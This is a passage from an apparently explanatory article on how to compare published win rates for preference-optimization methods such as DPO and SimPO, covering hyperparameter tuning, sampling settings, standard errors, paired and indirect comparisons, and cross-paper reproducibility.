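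The range of the search may be a bigger problem than its size. Meng and colleagues tried no β below 0.01 for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same two public datasets as the SimPO paper's Base setting but searched lower, and found that DPO's best β was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. For IPO, the best value of the corresponding parameter was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value in the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues may therefore have underestimated both methods.

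A new method can also have a parameter that needs a lot of tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tests one of its new methods with five values of a method-specific parameter, keeping β and the learning rate at standard DPO values. The win rate ranged from 2.4% to 23.5%, compared with 15.1% for the starting model. A survey that copies the 23.5% is reporting the best of five results, chosen by win rate.

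Choosing settings without looking at win rates avoids that advantage but may leave a baseline well below its best win rate. Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings with the lowest validation loss (the training loss measured on pairs held back from training) were often far from the best on chat benchmarks, and at the smallest size they were the worst. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* chose settings by reward accuracy, the share of held-back pairs in which the method's internal score is higher for the better answer. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ kept improving SimPO's reward accuracy after its win rate had begun to fall.

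It's hard to know how much tuning is enough. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied algorithms for control tasks, not language models. Searches often found strong settings well before the ranking of the algorithms became stable, and 25 to 50 trials per algorithm was a practical compromise. If preference optimization is similar, 12 settings for DPO could be enough to get a good model but too few to rank DPO against methods with similar performance.

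Results from tuning tables don't belong in a survey's main table. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes sweeps over the learning rate, β and batch size for several forms of DPO. It warns that the scores are comparable only within each table, because the sweeps used intermediate checkpoints and earlier versions of the evaluation suite.

### Comparisons that hold the rest fixed

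The best evidence about methods comes from teams that apply several methods to the same starting model and data, and tune each one. Two well-known comparisons from 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison and colleagues and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Shusheng Xu and colleagues, trained models with DPO and PPO on controlled data. Lambert summarizes this line of work as finding DPO "a hair behind". Ivison and colleagues credited better data with a gain of 8% and the switch to PPO with 2.5%.

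The finding about data has held up well. The ArmoRM labels had a similarly large effect, and Mahadik and colleagues found that even the best settings depend on the dataset. The advantage of reinforcement learning looks less general. Li (2026) compared DPO with SGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO led by 8.9 points on GSM8K, the maths test whose training problems Li had used. On MATH, a harder test, the two were almost level at 26.6% and 26.5%, and on a 0.5-billion-parameter model DPO was slightly ahead on GSM8K. These are accuracy scores, so they can't predict the difference in win rates.

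For methods that train directly on pairs, the most useful comparison is by Gorbatovski and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat, then trained it on UltraFeedback with eight methods and tried at least six values of β for each. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, in percent.

| Method | How the loss treats a pair | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Compares the two answers | 21.5 |
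| ORPO | Compares the two answers | 20.9 |
| IPO | Compares the two answers | 19.1 |
| DPO | Compares the two answers | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Scores each answer separately | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Scores each answer separately | 15.2 |
| NCA | Scores each answer separately | 15.1 |
| ASFT | Scores each answer separately | 13.5 |
| Starting model | – | 2.6 |

Training with any method added at least 10.9 points. The four methods that compare the two answers are within 2.5 points of each other, and their 95% confidence intervals, about ±2 points each, overlap. All four beat the four that score answers separately. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so a complete split in the predicted direction would happen by chance one time in 70 (p = 0.014). The same split appeared on Mistral 7B, but not clearly on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On Reddit summaries, an easier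 task, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%.

ORPO's high position depends on a change that Gorbatovski and colleagues made to its loss. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, they started from a fine-tuned model and kept the original loss's imitation term, much as Meng and colleagues had done, and got an LC win rate of 13.4%. Without the term, the win rate was 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. It's debatable whether the changed version should still be called ORPO, but a survey could list either number under that name.

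On the 8-billion-parameter model, the tuning covered 18 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO, but only seven values of β at one learning rate for SimPO. SimPO still came first, 2.5 points ahead of DPO, compared with a lead of 7.5 points on the same benchmark in the SimPO paper's Llama 3 Base setting. The wider tuning of DPO could plausibly explain the smaller lead, though the two teams started from different versions of Llama.

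Li reached a more sceptical conclusion after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. No variant was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. But Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1, far below the 2 to 10 used in the SimPO paper, so that result is weak evidence about SimPO when properly tuned. The test was also too weak to show that the other variants are equivalent to DPO. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five runs each and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, a similarly variable method would have needed a lead of about six points to count as significantly better, and ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant.

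Li also found that SimPO went from last among the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. Li used the same learning rate for every method and size, so the reversal may partly reflect which methods that rate suited. Even so, it's a good reason not to assume that a ranking from small models holds for larger ones.

For models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, a good variant's advantage over well-tuned DPO is probably between zero and five points. The low end comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues' close results, and the high end from SimPO's LC leads of 3.8 to 6.4 points in its inventors' own tests. Some variants are worse than DPO by a similar amount or more. If two papers used different preference labels, a five-point lead for one paper's method is weak evidence that the method is better, because changing the reward model alone changed DPO's score by 7.9 points.

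## Check how the answers were generated and how noisy the result is

Two teams can test the same model and report different win rates. Meng and colleagues measured an LC win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any training of their own. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 26.8% when the model always chose its most likely next token, and an average of 29.2% when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. Some of this spread comes from the settings used to generate the answers and some from chance, and either can be as large as the gaps between methods.

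### Temperature and other sampling settings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random. The temperature controls how random the draw is. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%.

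On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used the same temperature for every method within a setting: 0.7 for Mistral Base, 0.5 for Mistral Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama 3 settings. They took the Mistral values from the published configurations of two earlier models. They chose the Llama 3 value by trying five temperatures between 0.1 and 0.9 on a DPO model in the Base setting, so if it favours any method, it's probably DPO. On Arena-Hard, they always used greedy decoding.

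*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same temperatures and greedy decoding as the SimPO paper, which makes their results easier to compare. *Icon²* (2025), which trains models on preference data they generate themselves, and *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), which uses a language model to propose new loss functions, both use a temperature of 0.7 instead. *RainbowPO* does too, but the three papers' other settings differ.

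| Paper | Temperature | Other sampling settings | Length limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RainbowPO* | 0.7 | Top-p 0.1 | 4,096 |
| *Icon²* | 0.7 | Repetition penalty 1.05 | 2,048 |
| *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms* | 0.7 | – | 1,024 |

Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities sum to at least p. With a top-p of 0.1, the most likely token is the only one kept whenever its probability is at least 10%. *RainbowPO*'s answers are therefore close to greedy ones, despite the temperature of 0.7. Readers couldn't tell this from a survey that recorded only the temperature.

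A repetition penalty above 1 makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Song and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.2 slightly raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's result on AlpacaEval, so 1.05 probably makes little difference there. *Icon²* also used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which may matter more.

### Length limits, templates and software

A length limit affects some methods more than others. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) calls 2,048 tokens the standard maximum for AlpacaEval 2 and 4,096 for Arena-Hard. The DPO model that Meng and colleagues trained from Mistral Instruct gives answers averaging 1,808 characters, or roughly 450 tokens, so a limit of 1,024 tokens would rarely affect it. Their CPO model's answers average 3,245 characters, or roughly 800 tokens, so the same limit would probably cut many of them off.

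The generation software also has to recognise the stop token, the special token a chat model uses to mark the end of its answer. If it doesn't, the model may go on to write the user's next message and answer that too. The judge then sees a good answer followed by irrelevant text.

The chat template can also go wrong without producing an error. The documentation for the SimPO code warns that an updated Llama 3 tokenizer, when used with the vLLM generation software, sometimes puts two start-of-text tokens before the prompt instead of one, which can change the results. It recommends using the older tokenizer with the supplied templates. The size of this effect hasn't been measured, so a survey can't correct for it.

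The evaluation software can also change. SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a third-party summary of the code repository, says that reproducing the AlpacaEval 2 results requires version 0.6.2 of the software because later versions changed. This is secondhand, but it is consistent with the judge fix in that version's release notes. Other packages have their own defaults. EvalScope's example command for AlpacaEval 2 stops after 10 prompts, and a comment in it says to remove the limit for a formal evaluation. Someone who missed the comment would get a win rate with a margin of error of up to about 31 points.

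Best-of-n sampling changes the result more visibly. The model writes n answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks one to submit. Song and colleagues found that this could make models of about seven billion parameters match or exceed GPT-4 Turbo. A best-of-16 result reflects both the model and the reward model, so it needs its own row in a survey's table.

### Greedy and sampled answers can rank models differently

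Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with 16 sampled runs at a temperature of 1.0. These are their results for five of the seven models, in percent. The sampled figures are averages, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are LC win rates.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, greedy | AlpacaEval 2, sampled | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.8 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
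| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 19.1 | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 23.1 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 34.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 | 40.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.4 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.6 |

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised Llama's win rate by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered it by 5.1 on Arena-Hard. Qwen2 was slightly ahead of Llama on Arena-Hard with greedy decoding but behind it with sampling. Song and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because of their prompts. About half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding and debugging, where a random choice of token is more likely to make the answer worse.

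Mistral doesn't fit the pattern, since sampling lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Llama leads Mistral there by 11.4 points with greedy decoding and by 16.2 with sampling, so no single correction could convert greedy results into sampled ones.

Most preference-optimization papers use a temperature below 1.0, so the differences between those papers are probably smaller. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, higher temperatures improved the AlpacaEval result only slightly. A gap of one or two points between papers with different decoding settings is still weak evidence about their methods.

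### The standard error of a win rate

Even with identical settings, another set of 805 prompts would have given a different win rate. The standard error estimates how much:

SE = √( Var(s) / n )

The standard error of a raw win rate is √(Var(s)/n), where s is the judge's preference on a prompt, Var(s) is its variance across prompts and n is the number of prompts. If every judgment is a win or a loss, the variance is p(1−p) for a win rate p, which is largest when p is 0.5. For 805 prompts, the standard error is therefore at most √(0.25/805), or about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it is at most ±3.5 points.

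The standard error is smaller when the judge returns probabilities instead of wins and losses, because probabilities are less extreme. Meng and colleagues report 1.3 points for the Mistral Instruct DPO model, which has a raw win rate of 24.9%. Using wins and losses would have given 1.5 points. Meng and colleagues call the 1.3 a standard deviation, but it almost certainly comes from the AlpacaEval software, which calculates a standard error across prompts. It doesn't measure how much the win rate would vary if they trained the model again.

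Readers can also use the formula to check a paper's numbers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a raw win rate of 16.77% for DPO on Llama 3 Base, with a standard error of 1.3176. 135 wins and 670 losses would give exactly these figures. Five other Llama rows also match whole-number counts of wins and losses, so these runs almost certainly didn't use the probabilities that AlpacaEval 2 normally uses. In the same table, SelectiveDPO has a win rate of 30.43% and a standard error of 1.763. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 30.43% can't have a standard error above 1.62, so either at least one of these numbers is wrong or the run covered fewer prompts.

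Counting judgments instead of prompts makes the standard error too small. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard each produce two judgments per prompt, and because these aren't independent, the calculation should group them by prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such clustered data.

Such errors may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the 1.3-point standard error above, the correct value would be between 2.2 and 3.3 points.

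### The difference between two methods

In the Mistral Instruct setting, DPO has a raw win rate of 24.9% and R-DPO has 24.5%, each with a standard error of 1.3 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.3² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.84

and the 95% interval would be ±3.6 points. DPO's advantage could be anything from −3.2 to 4.0 points. The LC win rates have the opposite order, with R-DPO ahead by 0.5.

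The results aren't really independent, because both models answered the same prompts. If a prompt is hard for one, it's often hard for the other, and subtracting the two scores on each prompt removes that shared difficulty. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which calculates the standard error from the differences:

SE_paired = √( Var(s_A − s_B) / n ) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B )

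Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. The intervals are for two win rates that each have a standard error of 1.3 points.

| Correlation between the models' scores | 95% interval of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | ±3.6 points |
| 0.3 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.5 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.7 | ±2.0 points |

A reader can't calculate the correlation from two published win rates, because that requires both models' scores on every prompt. Some leads can be judged without it. DPO's 0.4-point lead over R-DPO would be significant only if the correlation were above 0.98, which is implausible. SimPO's 9.9-point lead over DPO in the same setting is significant even if the results are treated as independent.

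In the Llama 3 Instruct setting, whether SimPO's lead over DPO is significant depends on the correlation between their per-prompt scores. SimPO has a raw win rate of 40.5% and DPO has 37.9%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is ±3.9 points, so the 2.6-point lead isn't significant. It would be significant if the correlation were above about 0.55. Anyone with the stored judgments could calculate the correlation quickly.

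Copied baselines usually rule out a paired analysis. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) compares its method, BPO, with figures copied from the SimPO paper. On Mistral Base, BPO leads SimPO by 20.9% to 20.8% in raw win rate and by 23.7% to 21.4% in LC win rate. If the two raw win rates are treated as independent, the interval for their difference is ±3.5 points. If the LC interval is similar, neither lead is convincing.

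A survey of ten methods also has 45 pairs to compare. If all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear significantly different at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to a single test of whether several models differ at all. With two models, this test gives the same result as Miller's method.

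### Answers, judges and training runs add their own noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. If the model sampled one answer per prompt, the usual standard error includes both kinds of noise but doesn't show how much comes from each.

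Song and colleagues' repeated runs measure the variation from generating new answers, along with any randomness in the judge. Over 16 runs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate had a standard deviation of 0.88 points, with 2.8 points between the best and worst runs. Meng and colleagues report a standard error of 1.3 for the same model's raw win rate. Comparing the squares of these two numbers suggests that answers and judging cause a little under half of the total variance. This estimate is rough because the temperatures and the type of win rate differ.

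Pairing can't remove this noise, since each model's answers vary separately. If this source gives each of two models a standard deviation of 0.88, the standard deviation of their difference is 1.24, which alone gives an interval of ±2.4 points. Preference training may reduce this noise, as Song and colleagues found less variation on AlpacaEval after it. The variation can be large, with 8.6 points between Qwen2-7B-Instruct's best and worst runs.

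Miller recommends generating several answers per question and averaging their scores. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the noise. To measure how much of the noise comes from the judge, a team would need to run the judge repeatedly on the same stored answers.

Win rates also vary with the random seed used in training, which can change the order of the data. In most papers, researchers train each model only once and can't measure this variation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained every model three times in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, which introduced MC-PO, a method that chooses the worse answer in each pair during training. The table gives average win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts and standard deviations across the three runs, with Mistral Large as the judge.

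| Method | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 64.2 ± 1.0 |
| SimPO | 18.6 ± 2.6 | 33.7 ± 1.4 | 54.3 ± 1.5 |
| CPO | 24.3 ± 0.4 | 29.1 ± 1.0 | 65.3 ± 0.5 |
| MC-PO | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |

Across all 12 methods and three starting models, the median standard deviation was about 0.7 points, so most results were fairly stable. The exception was DPO on Mistral, which had a standard deviation of 11.9 points on Arena-Hard. On the AlpacaEval prompts, MC-PO's average lead over DPO with Mistral was 5.8 points, but with three runs each and so much variation, the 95% interval is about ±17 points. A paper that trained DPO once could easily have reported a win rate of 18% or 32%.

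Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, and these figures also include noise from the answers and the judge. They also aren't estimates for the SimPO paper's settings. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) repeated its method's training with different seeds and found only marginal changes.

A new seed doesn't always produce a different training run. In Li's comparison of DPO with its variants, 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds. It's worth checking that the final losses differ before counting five runs as independent.

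### Picking the best result on the test benchmark

Reporting the highest win rate from several runs favors lucky runs, even if every run uses the same model. A wide search over training settings has the same effect. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.9 points, the best of two runs would be about 0.5 points above the average, the best of five about 1.0, and the best of twenty about 1.7.

When a team tries several temperatures or checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2 and reports the best result, some of the improvement may be real, but some will be luck. Even the real part may apply only to the benchmark's 805 prompts, if the chosen checkpoint happens to suit them.

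Meng and colleagues tune each baseline and report its best result, while Chen and colleagues report averages over three final checkpoints. A survey that compares a best result with an average could give the first paper's method an advantage of a point or more, even if the judge and all other settings match.

A team can avoid this problem by choosing the temperature and checkpoint on separate prompts, then running the benchmark once. If it has already used the benchmark to choose, it can remove the luck in the original answers by generating new ones from the selected checkpoint. The score will still benefit from the choice of a checkpoint that suits those particular prompts, and the team can detect that advantage only by testing on new prompts.

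## Decide which results can be combined, and how

Few pairs of papers pass every check, so a survey usually has to work with results whose protocols differ somewhat. The table lists six ways to use such results together, from safest to weakest.

| Approach | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run released checkpoints under one protocol | Model weights, a judge and computing time | The weights are the ones the papers tested, and the setup suits every model |
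| Re-judge stored answers | The text of each model's answers | The papers generated their answers in comparable ways |
| Compare within-paper contrasts | Both methods in each paper | A method's lead stays about the same when the protocol changes |
| Make an indirect comparison | A baseline that both papers tested | The papers are similar, and the baseline is equally good in both |
| Convert win rates between references | One reference's win rate against the other | Each model has a single strength under a given judge |
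| List raw win rates side by side | Nothing | Differences in protocol don't matter |

All six compare trained models, so their results also reflect differences in training data and tuning. To compare the methods themselves, a team has to train the same starting model with each one, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did.

### Run the models or the judge again

Re-running released checkpoints gives every model the same prompts, decoding settings, reference answers and judge. This puts the scores on the same scale, but any mistake in the setup affects them all. When Qu and colleagues re-ran the SimPO checkpoints on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, the starting model scored 9.2%, DPO 2.3% and SimPO 1.8%, although preference training had improved the same models on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. A ranking that conflicts with earlier results in this way isn't usable until someone explains the conflict.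 Including a model with a well-established score helps, because a very different result for that model is an early warning of a problem with the setup.

Re-judging stored answers skips the generation step. The AlpacaEval documentation lists a price of under $14 per thousand comparisons, so judging ten models on all 805 prompts would cost less than $113. The judge can be a current model, as long as it judges every answer. Re-judging doesn't remove the effects of different temperatures or length limits, because those settings already affected the stored answers.

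Stored answers also let a survey's writers compare models from two papers directly instead of through GPT-4 Turbo, which can be far more efficient. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on human votes from Chatbot Arena. For closely related models, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 points. Estimates from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off, however many votes there were.

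A survey should also check any claim that a paper re-ran checkpoints. Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, propose an addition to DPO-like methods and say that they evaluated the released SimPO checkpoints to get their baselines. But 58 of their 60 baseline win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard equal, to the decimal, those that Meng and colleagues reported in the SimPO paper. Li, Lan and Qi generated answers at a temperature of 0.7, while Meng and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and greedy decoding on Arena-Hard, so a real re-run would be very unlikely to match so closely. The MT-Bench grades that *InSPO* attributes to GPT-4o also equal those that Meng and colleagues got from GPT-4 Turbo. The baselines are almost certainly copies, so a survey shouldn't count them as a second measurement.

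### The size of a gain depends on the scale

If nothing can be rerun, within-paper contrasts are the next best choice, because much of the protocol's effect cancels out. How much cancels depends on the scale. DPO's raw win rates in the SimPO paper lead to opposite conclusions in percentage points and in log-odds, as did the LC win rates discussed earlier.

| Starting model | Before | After DPO | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
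|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 4.6% | 15.5% | 10.9 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 25.3% | 37.9% | 12.6 | 0.59 |

In log-odds, the gain in the Base setting is

ln(0.155/0.845) − ln(0.046/0.954) = −1.70 + 3.03 ≈ 1.34

DPO multiplied the Base model's odds of winning by 3.8 and the Instruct model's by 1.8, although the Instruct model's win rate rose by more percentage points.

Percentage points are useful in practice because they show how many more prompts in a hundred the model will win. Log-odds are usually better for comparing gains at different levels, because they don't make weak models' gains look small. However, they magnify errors near 0%. A one-point error changes the log-odds by about 0.23 at a win rate of 4.6%, but by only about 0.05 at 25.3%.

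A method's advantage varies between settings whether it is measured in raw win rate or in log-odds. Across the four Mistral and Llama settings, SimPO's lead over DPO ranges from 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points in raw win rate, and from 0.11 to 0.61 in log-odds. It's best to calculate both and distrust any conclusion that holds on only one scale. The choice of scale rarely matters when two methods have similar win rates and the same starting model.

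### Indirect comparisons come from medicine

Medical researchers often want to compare two drugs that no trial has tested against each other. Bucher, Guyatt and colleagues (1997), in *The Results of Direct and Indirect Treatment Comparisons in Meta-Analysis of Randomized Controlled Trials*, described a simple solution for drugs that trials have compared with the same control. If d(A,B) is A's advantage over B, then

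d(A,C) = d(A,B) − d(C,B)

Var[d(A,C)] = Var[d(A,B)] + Var[d(C,B)]

An indirect comparison subtracts one advantage from another, but their variances add, so the result is always less precise than either of the contrasts it uses. If both contrasts are equally precise, the result has twice the variance of each.

Bucher and colleagues warned against the simpler approach of comparing the results for each drug without the control groups from its trials. A table of raw win rates makes the same kind of comparison. The patients in one set of trials may have been healthier to begin with. Subtracting the control group's result from the drug group's result in each trial removes the effect of that difference, provided it affects both groups equally.

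Their own example also shows the method's limits. They compared two treatments for preventing a type of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave a ratio of 0.37, where 1 would mean no difference, while trials that compared the two directly gave 0.64. Both favoured the same treatment, but the indirect estimate made its advantage look much larger.

Network meta-analysis extends this idea to many treatments. Each treatment is a point in a network, each tested pair is a line, and the analysis combines all the direct and indirect routes between two points. More precise routes get more weight. The *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*, a standard guide to reviewing medical trials, sets two main requirements. The studies have to be similar in everything that could change the size of an effect, which the handbook calls transitivity, and direct and indirect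 estimates have to agree where both exist, which it calls coherence. (This is a different kind of transitivity from the consistency of a judge's preferences.)

Win rates from different papers are similar enough to combine if the papers use the same starting model, preference data and benchmark protocol, and tune their baselines equally well. The last condition is easy to miss because every paper calls its baseline "DPO". In Qu and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 Base, changing only β lowered DPO's LC win rate from 19.2% to 6.6%.

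| β | DPO, LC win rate | Lead of their best LSC-DPO model (22.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 16.1 |

The new method, LSC-DPO, would look like it had four times as large a lead over DPO if DPO's β had been left at 0.1. An indirect comparison through DPO would carry all of that exaggeration into the estimated difference between LSC-DPO and another method. It would be like comparing two drugs through a control drug that one trial gave at the right dose and the other at the wrong one.

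Repeating an indirect comparison through a second baseline can show that it is unreliable. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives each training pair its own target margin. In the paper's first Llama 3 Instruct setting, AlphaDPO beats SimPO by 2.8 LC points and DPO by 6.4. On Llama 3 Base, LSC-DPO beats SimPO by 3.0 points and DPO by 3.5. LSC-DPO therefore leads AlphaDPO by 0.2 points when compared through SimPO, but trails it by 2.9 when compared through DPO. A survey should report neither number, because the starting models and data differ and the comparison would fail the similarity requirement even if the two estimates agreed.

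The variance formula treats the two contrasts as independent, which is reasonable for trials with different patients. But papers on preference optimization reuse the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts. If those prompts happen to suit one method, they suit it in every paper, and averaging more papers won't remove that advantage.

### Two papers can agree on one model and disagree on another

The SimPO and LSC-DPO papers are a good test of whether results agree across papers, since Qu and colleagues followed the SimPO training setup on Llama 3 Base in the LSC-DPO paper. SimPO's length-controlled win rate is 3.8 points higher than DPO's in the SimPO paper but only 0.5 points higher in the LSC-DPO paper.

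The two leads differ by 3.3 points, which could be chance. If each win rate has a standard error of 1.3 points and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference between the leads is about ±3.6 points. The papers therefore don't contradict each other, but this test could barely distinguish a lead of 3.8 points from no lead.

The order of the methods is more consistent between the SimPO and LSC-DPO papers than the distances between them. Six methods appear in both papers, excluding those that the SimPO paper labels inconsistently: DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, with SimPO first and ORPO last in both. But ORPO trails DPO by 6.0 points in the SimPO paper and by 12.8 in the LSC-DPO paper, where it also scores slightly below the starting model.

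The results for Mistral Instruct are less reassuring. These are LC win rates from Meng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues.

| Method | SimPO paper | AlphaDPO paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 19.0 | +1.9 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 20.3 | −6.5 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 21.4 | −5.9 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 19.4 | −5.1 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 22.3 | +2.0 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 26.2 | +2.4 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 24.0 | −0.5 |
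| SimPO | 32.1 | 30.2 | −1.9 |

DPO beats IPO by 6.5 points in the SimPO paper but loses to it by 2.0 in the AlphaDPO paper. The results differ even though both papers used the preference dataset released with the SimPO paper, in which the reward model PairRM ranked the answers. Both also started from the same version of Mistral and used the same decoding settings.

They ran their own tuning search and report that the original SimPO results no longer directly apply because the Llama and Mistral models have been updated. Before preference training, the model scored 1.9 points higher than in the SimPO paper, so either something outside preference training had changed or chance played a part. A higher starting score doesn't explain DPO's drop.

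Variation between training runs is a plausible cause of the drop, since Chen and colleagues' three DPO runs on another Mistral model had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. But R-DPO and KTO fell by almost as much as DPO, which would be a coincidence if the runs varied independently. A tuning choice that affected all three methods seems at least as likely.

The two papers' rankings of the seven trained methods have a correlation of only 0.08 on Mistral. The same teams' rankings of these methods have a correlation of 0.93 in the first Llama 3 Instruct setting. Good agreement on one model therefore doesn't show that two papers' results are compatible on another.

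Because both papers tested DPO, IPO and SimPO on Mistral, their results can also show how well an indirect comparison would have worked. The table gives an estimate of SimPO's lead over IPO, using DPO as the common baseline.

| SimPO's lead over DPO | IPO's lead over DPO | SimPO's lead over IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (SimPO paper) | −6.5 (SimPO paper) | 11.8, direct |
| 9.9 (AlphaDPO paper) | 2.0 (AlphaDPO paper) | 7.9, direct |
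| 5.3 (SimPO paper) | 2.0 (AlphaDPO paper) | 3.3, indirect |
| 9.9 (AlphaDPO paper) | −6.5 (SimPO paper) | 16.4, indirect |

The direct estimates differ by 3.9 points and the indirect ones by 13.1. Comparing the raw win rates across papers gives 9.8 or 9.9 points, closer to the direct estimates than either indirect result. Subtracting a baseline helps only if the protocol shifts every method by a similar amount. If the baseline is the least stable result in the table, subtracting it makes the comparison worse.

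### DPO and SimPO in repeated tests

The next table compares Meng and colleagues' results for DPO and SimPO with later results for the same type of starting model and preference data. All figures are LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Original: DPO, SimPO | SimPO's lead | Repeat: DPO, SimPO | SimPO's lead | Repeated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 18.2, 22.0 | 3.8 | 19.2, 19.7 | 0.5 | Qu and colleagues |
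| Llama-3-8B, Instruct, PairRM labels | 40.3, 44.7 | 4.4 | 40.2, 43.8 | 3.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 48.2, 53.7 | 5.5 | 51.9, 55.6 | 3.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 26.8, 32.1 | 5.3 | 20.3, 30.2 | 9.9 | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.8, 72.4 | 4.6 | 70.4, 72.4 | 2.0 | Wu and colleagues |

(Wu and colleagues' list of datasets names only the ArmoRM labels for Llama 3. They describe ArmoRM as what sets their second Llama setting apart, so the first presumably used PairRM.)

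SimPO leads DPO every time, by an average of 4.7 points in the original tests and 3.9 in the repeats. Without Mistral, where DPO did unusually badly in the repeat, the averages are 4.6 and 2.5. The figure from the repeats is probably fairer, because Qu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues were promoting other methods and had little reason to favour either SimPO or DPO.

SimPO's advantage depends partly on length control. DPO has a higher raw win rate than SimPO in three of Wu and colleagues' four settings, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. Results from other models and protocols are even more mixed.

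| Starting model | Team | Measure | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Base | Qu and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, LC | 17.2 | 16.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval prompts, Mistral Large as judge | 33.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
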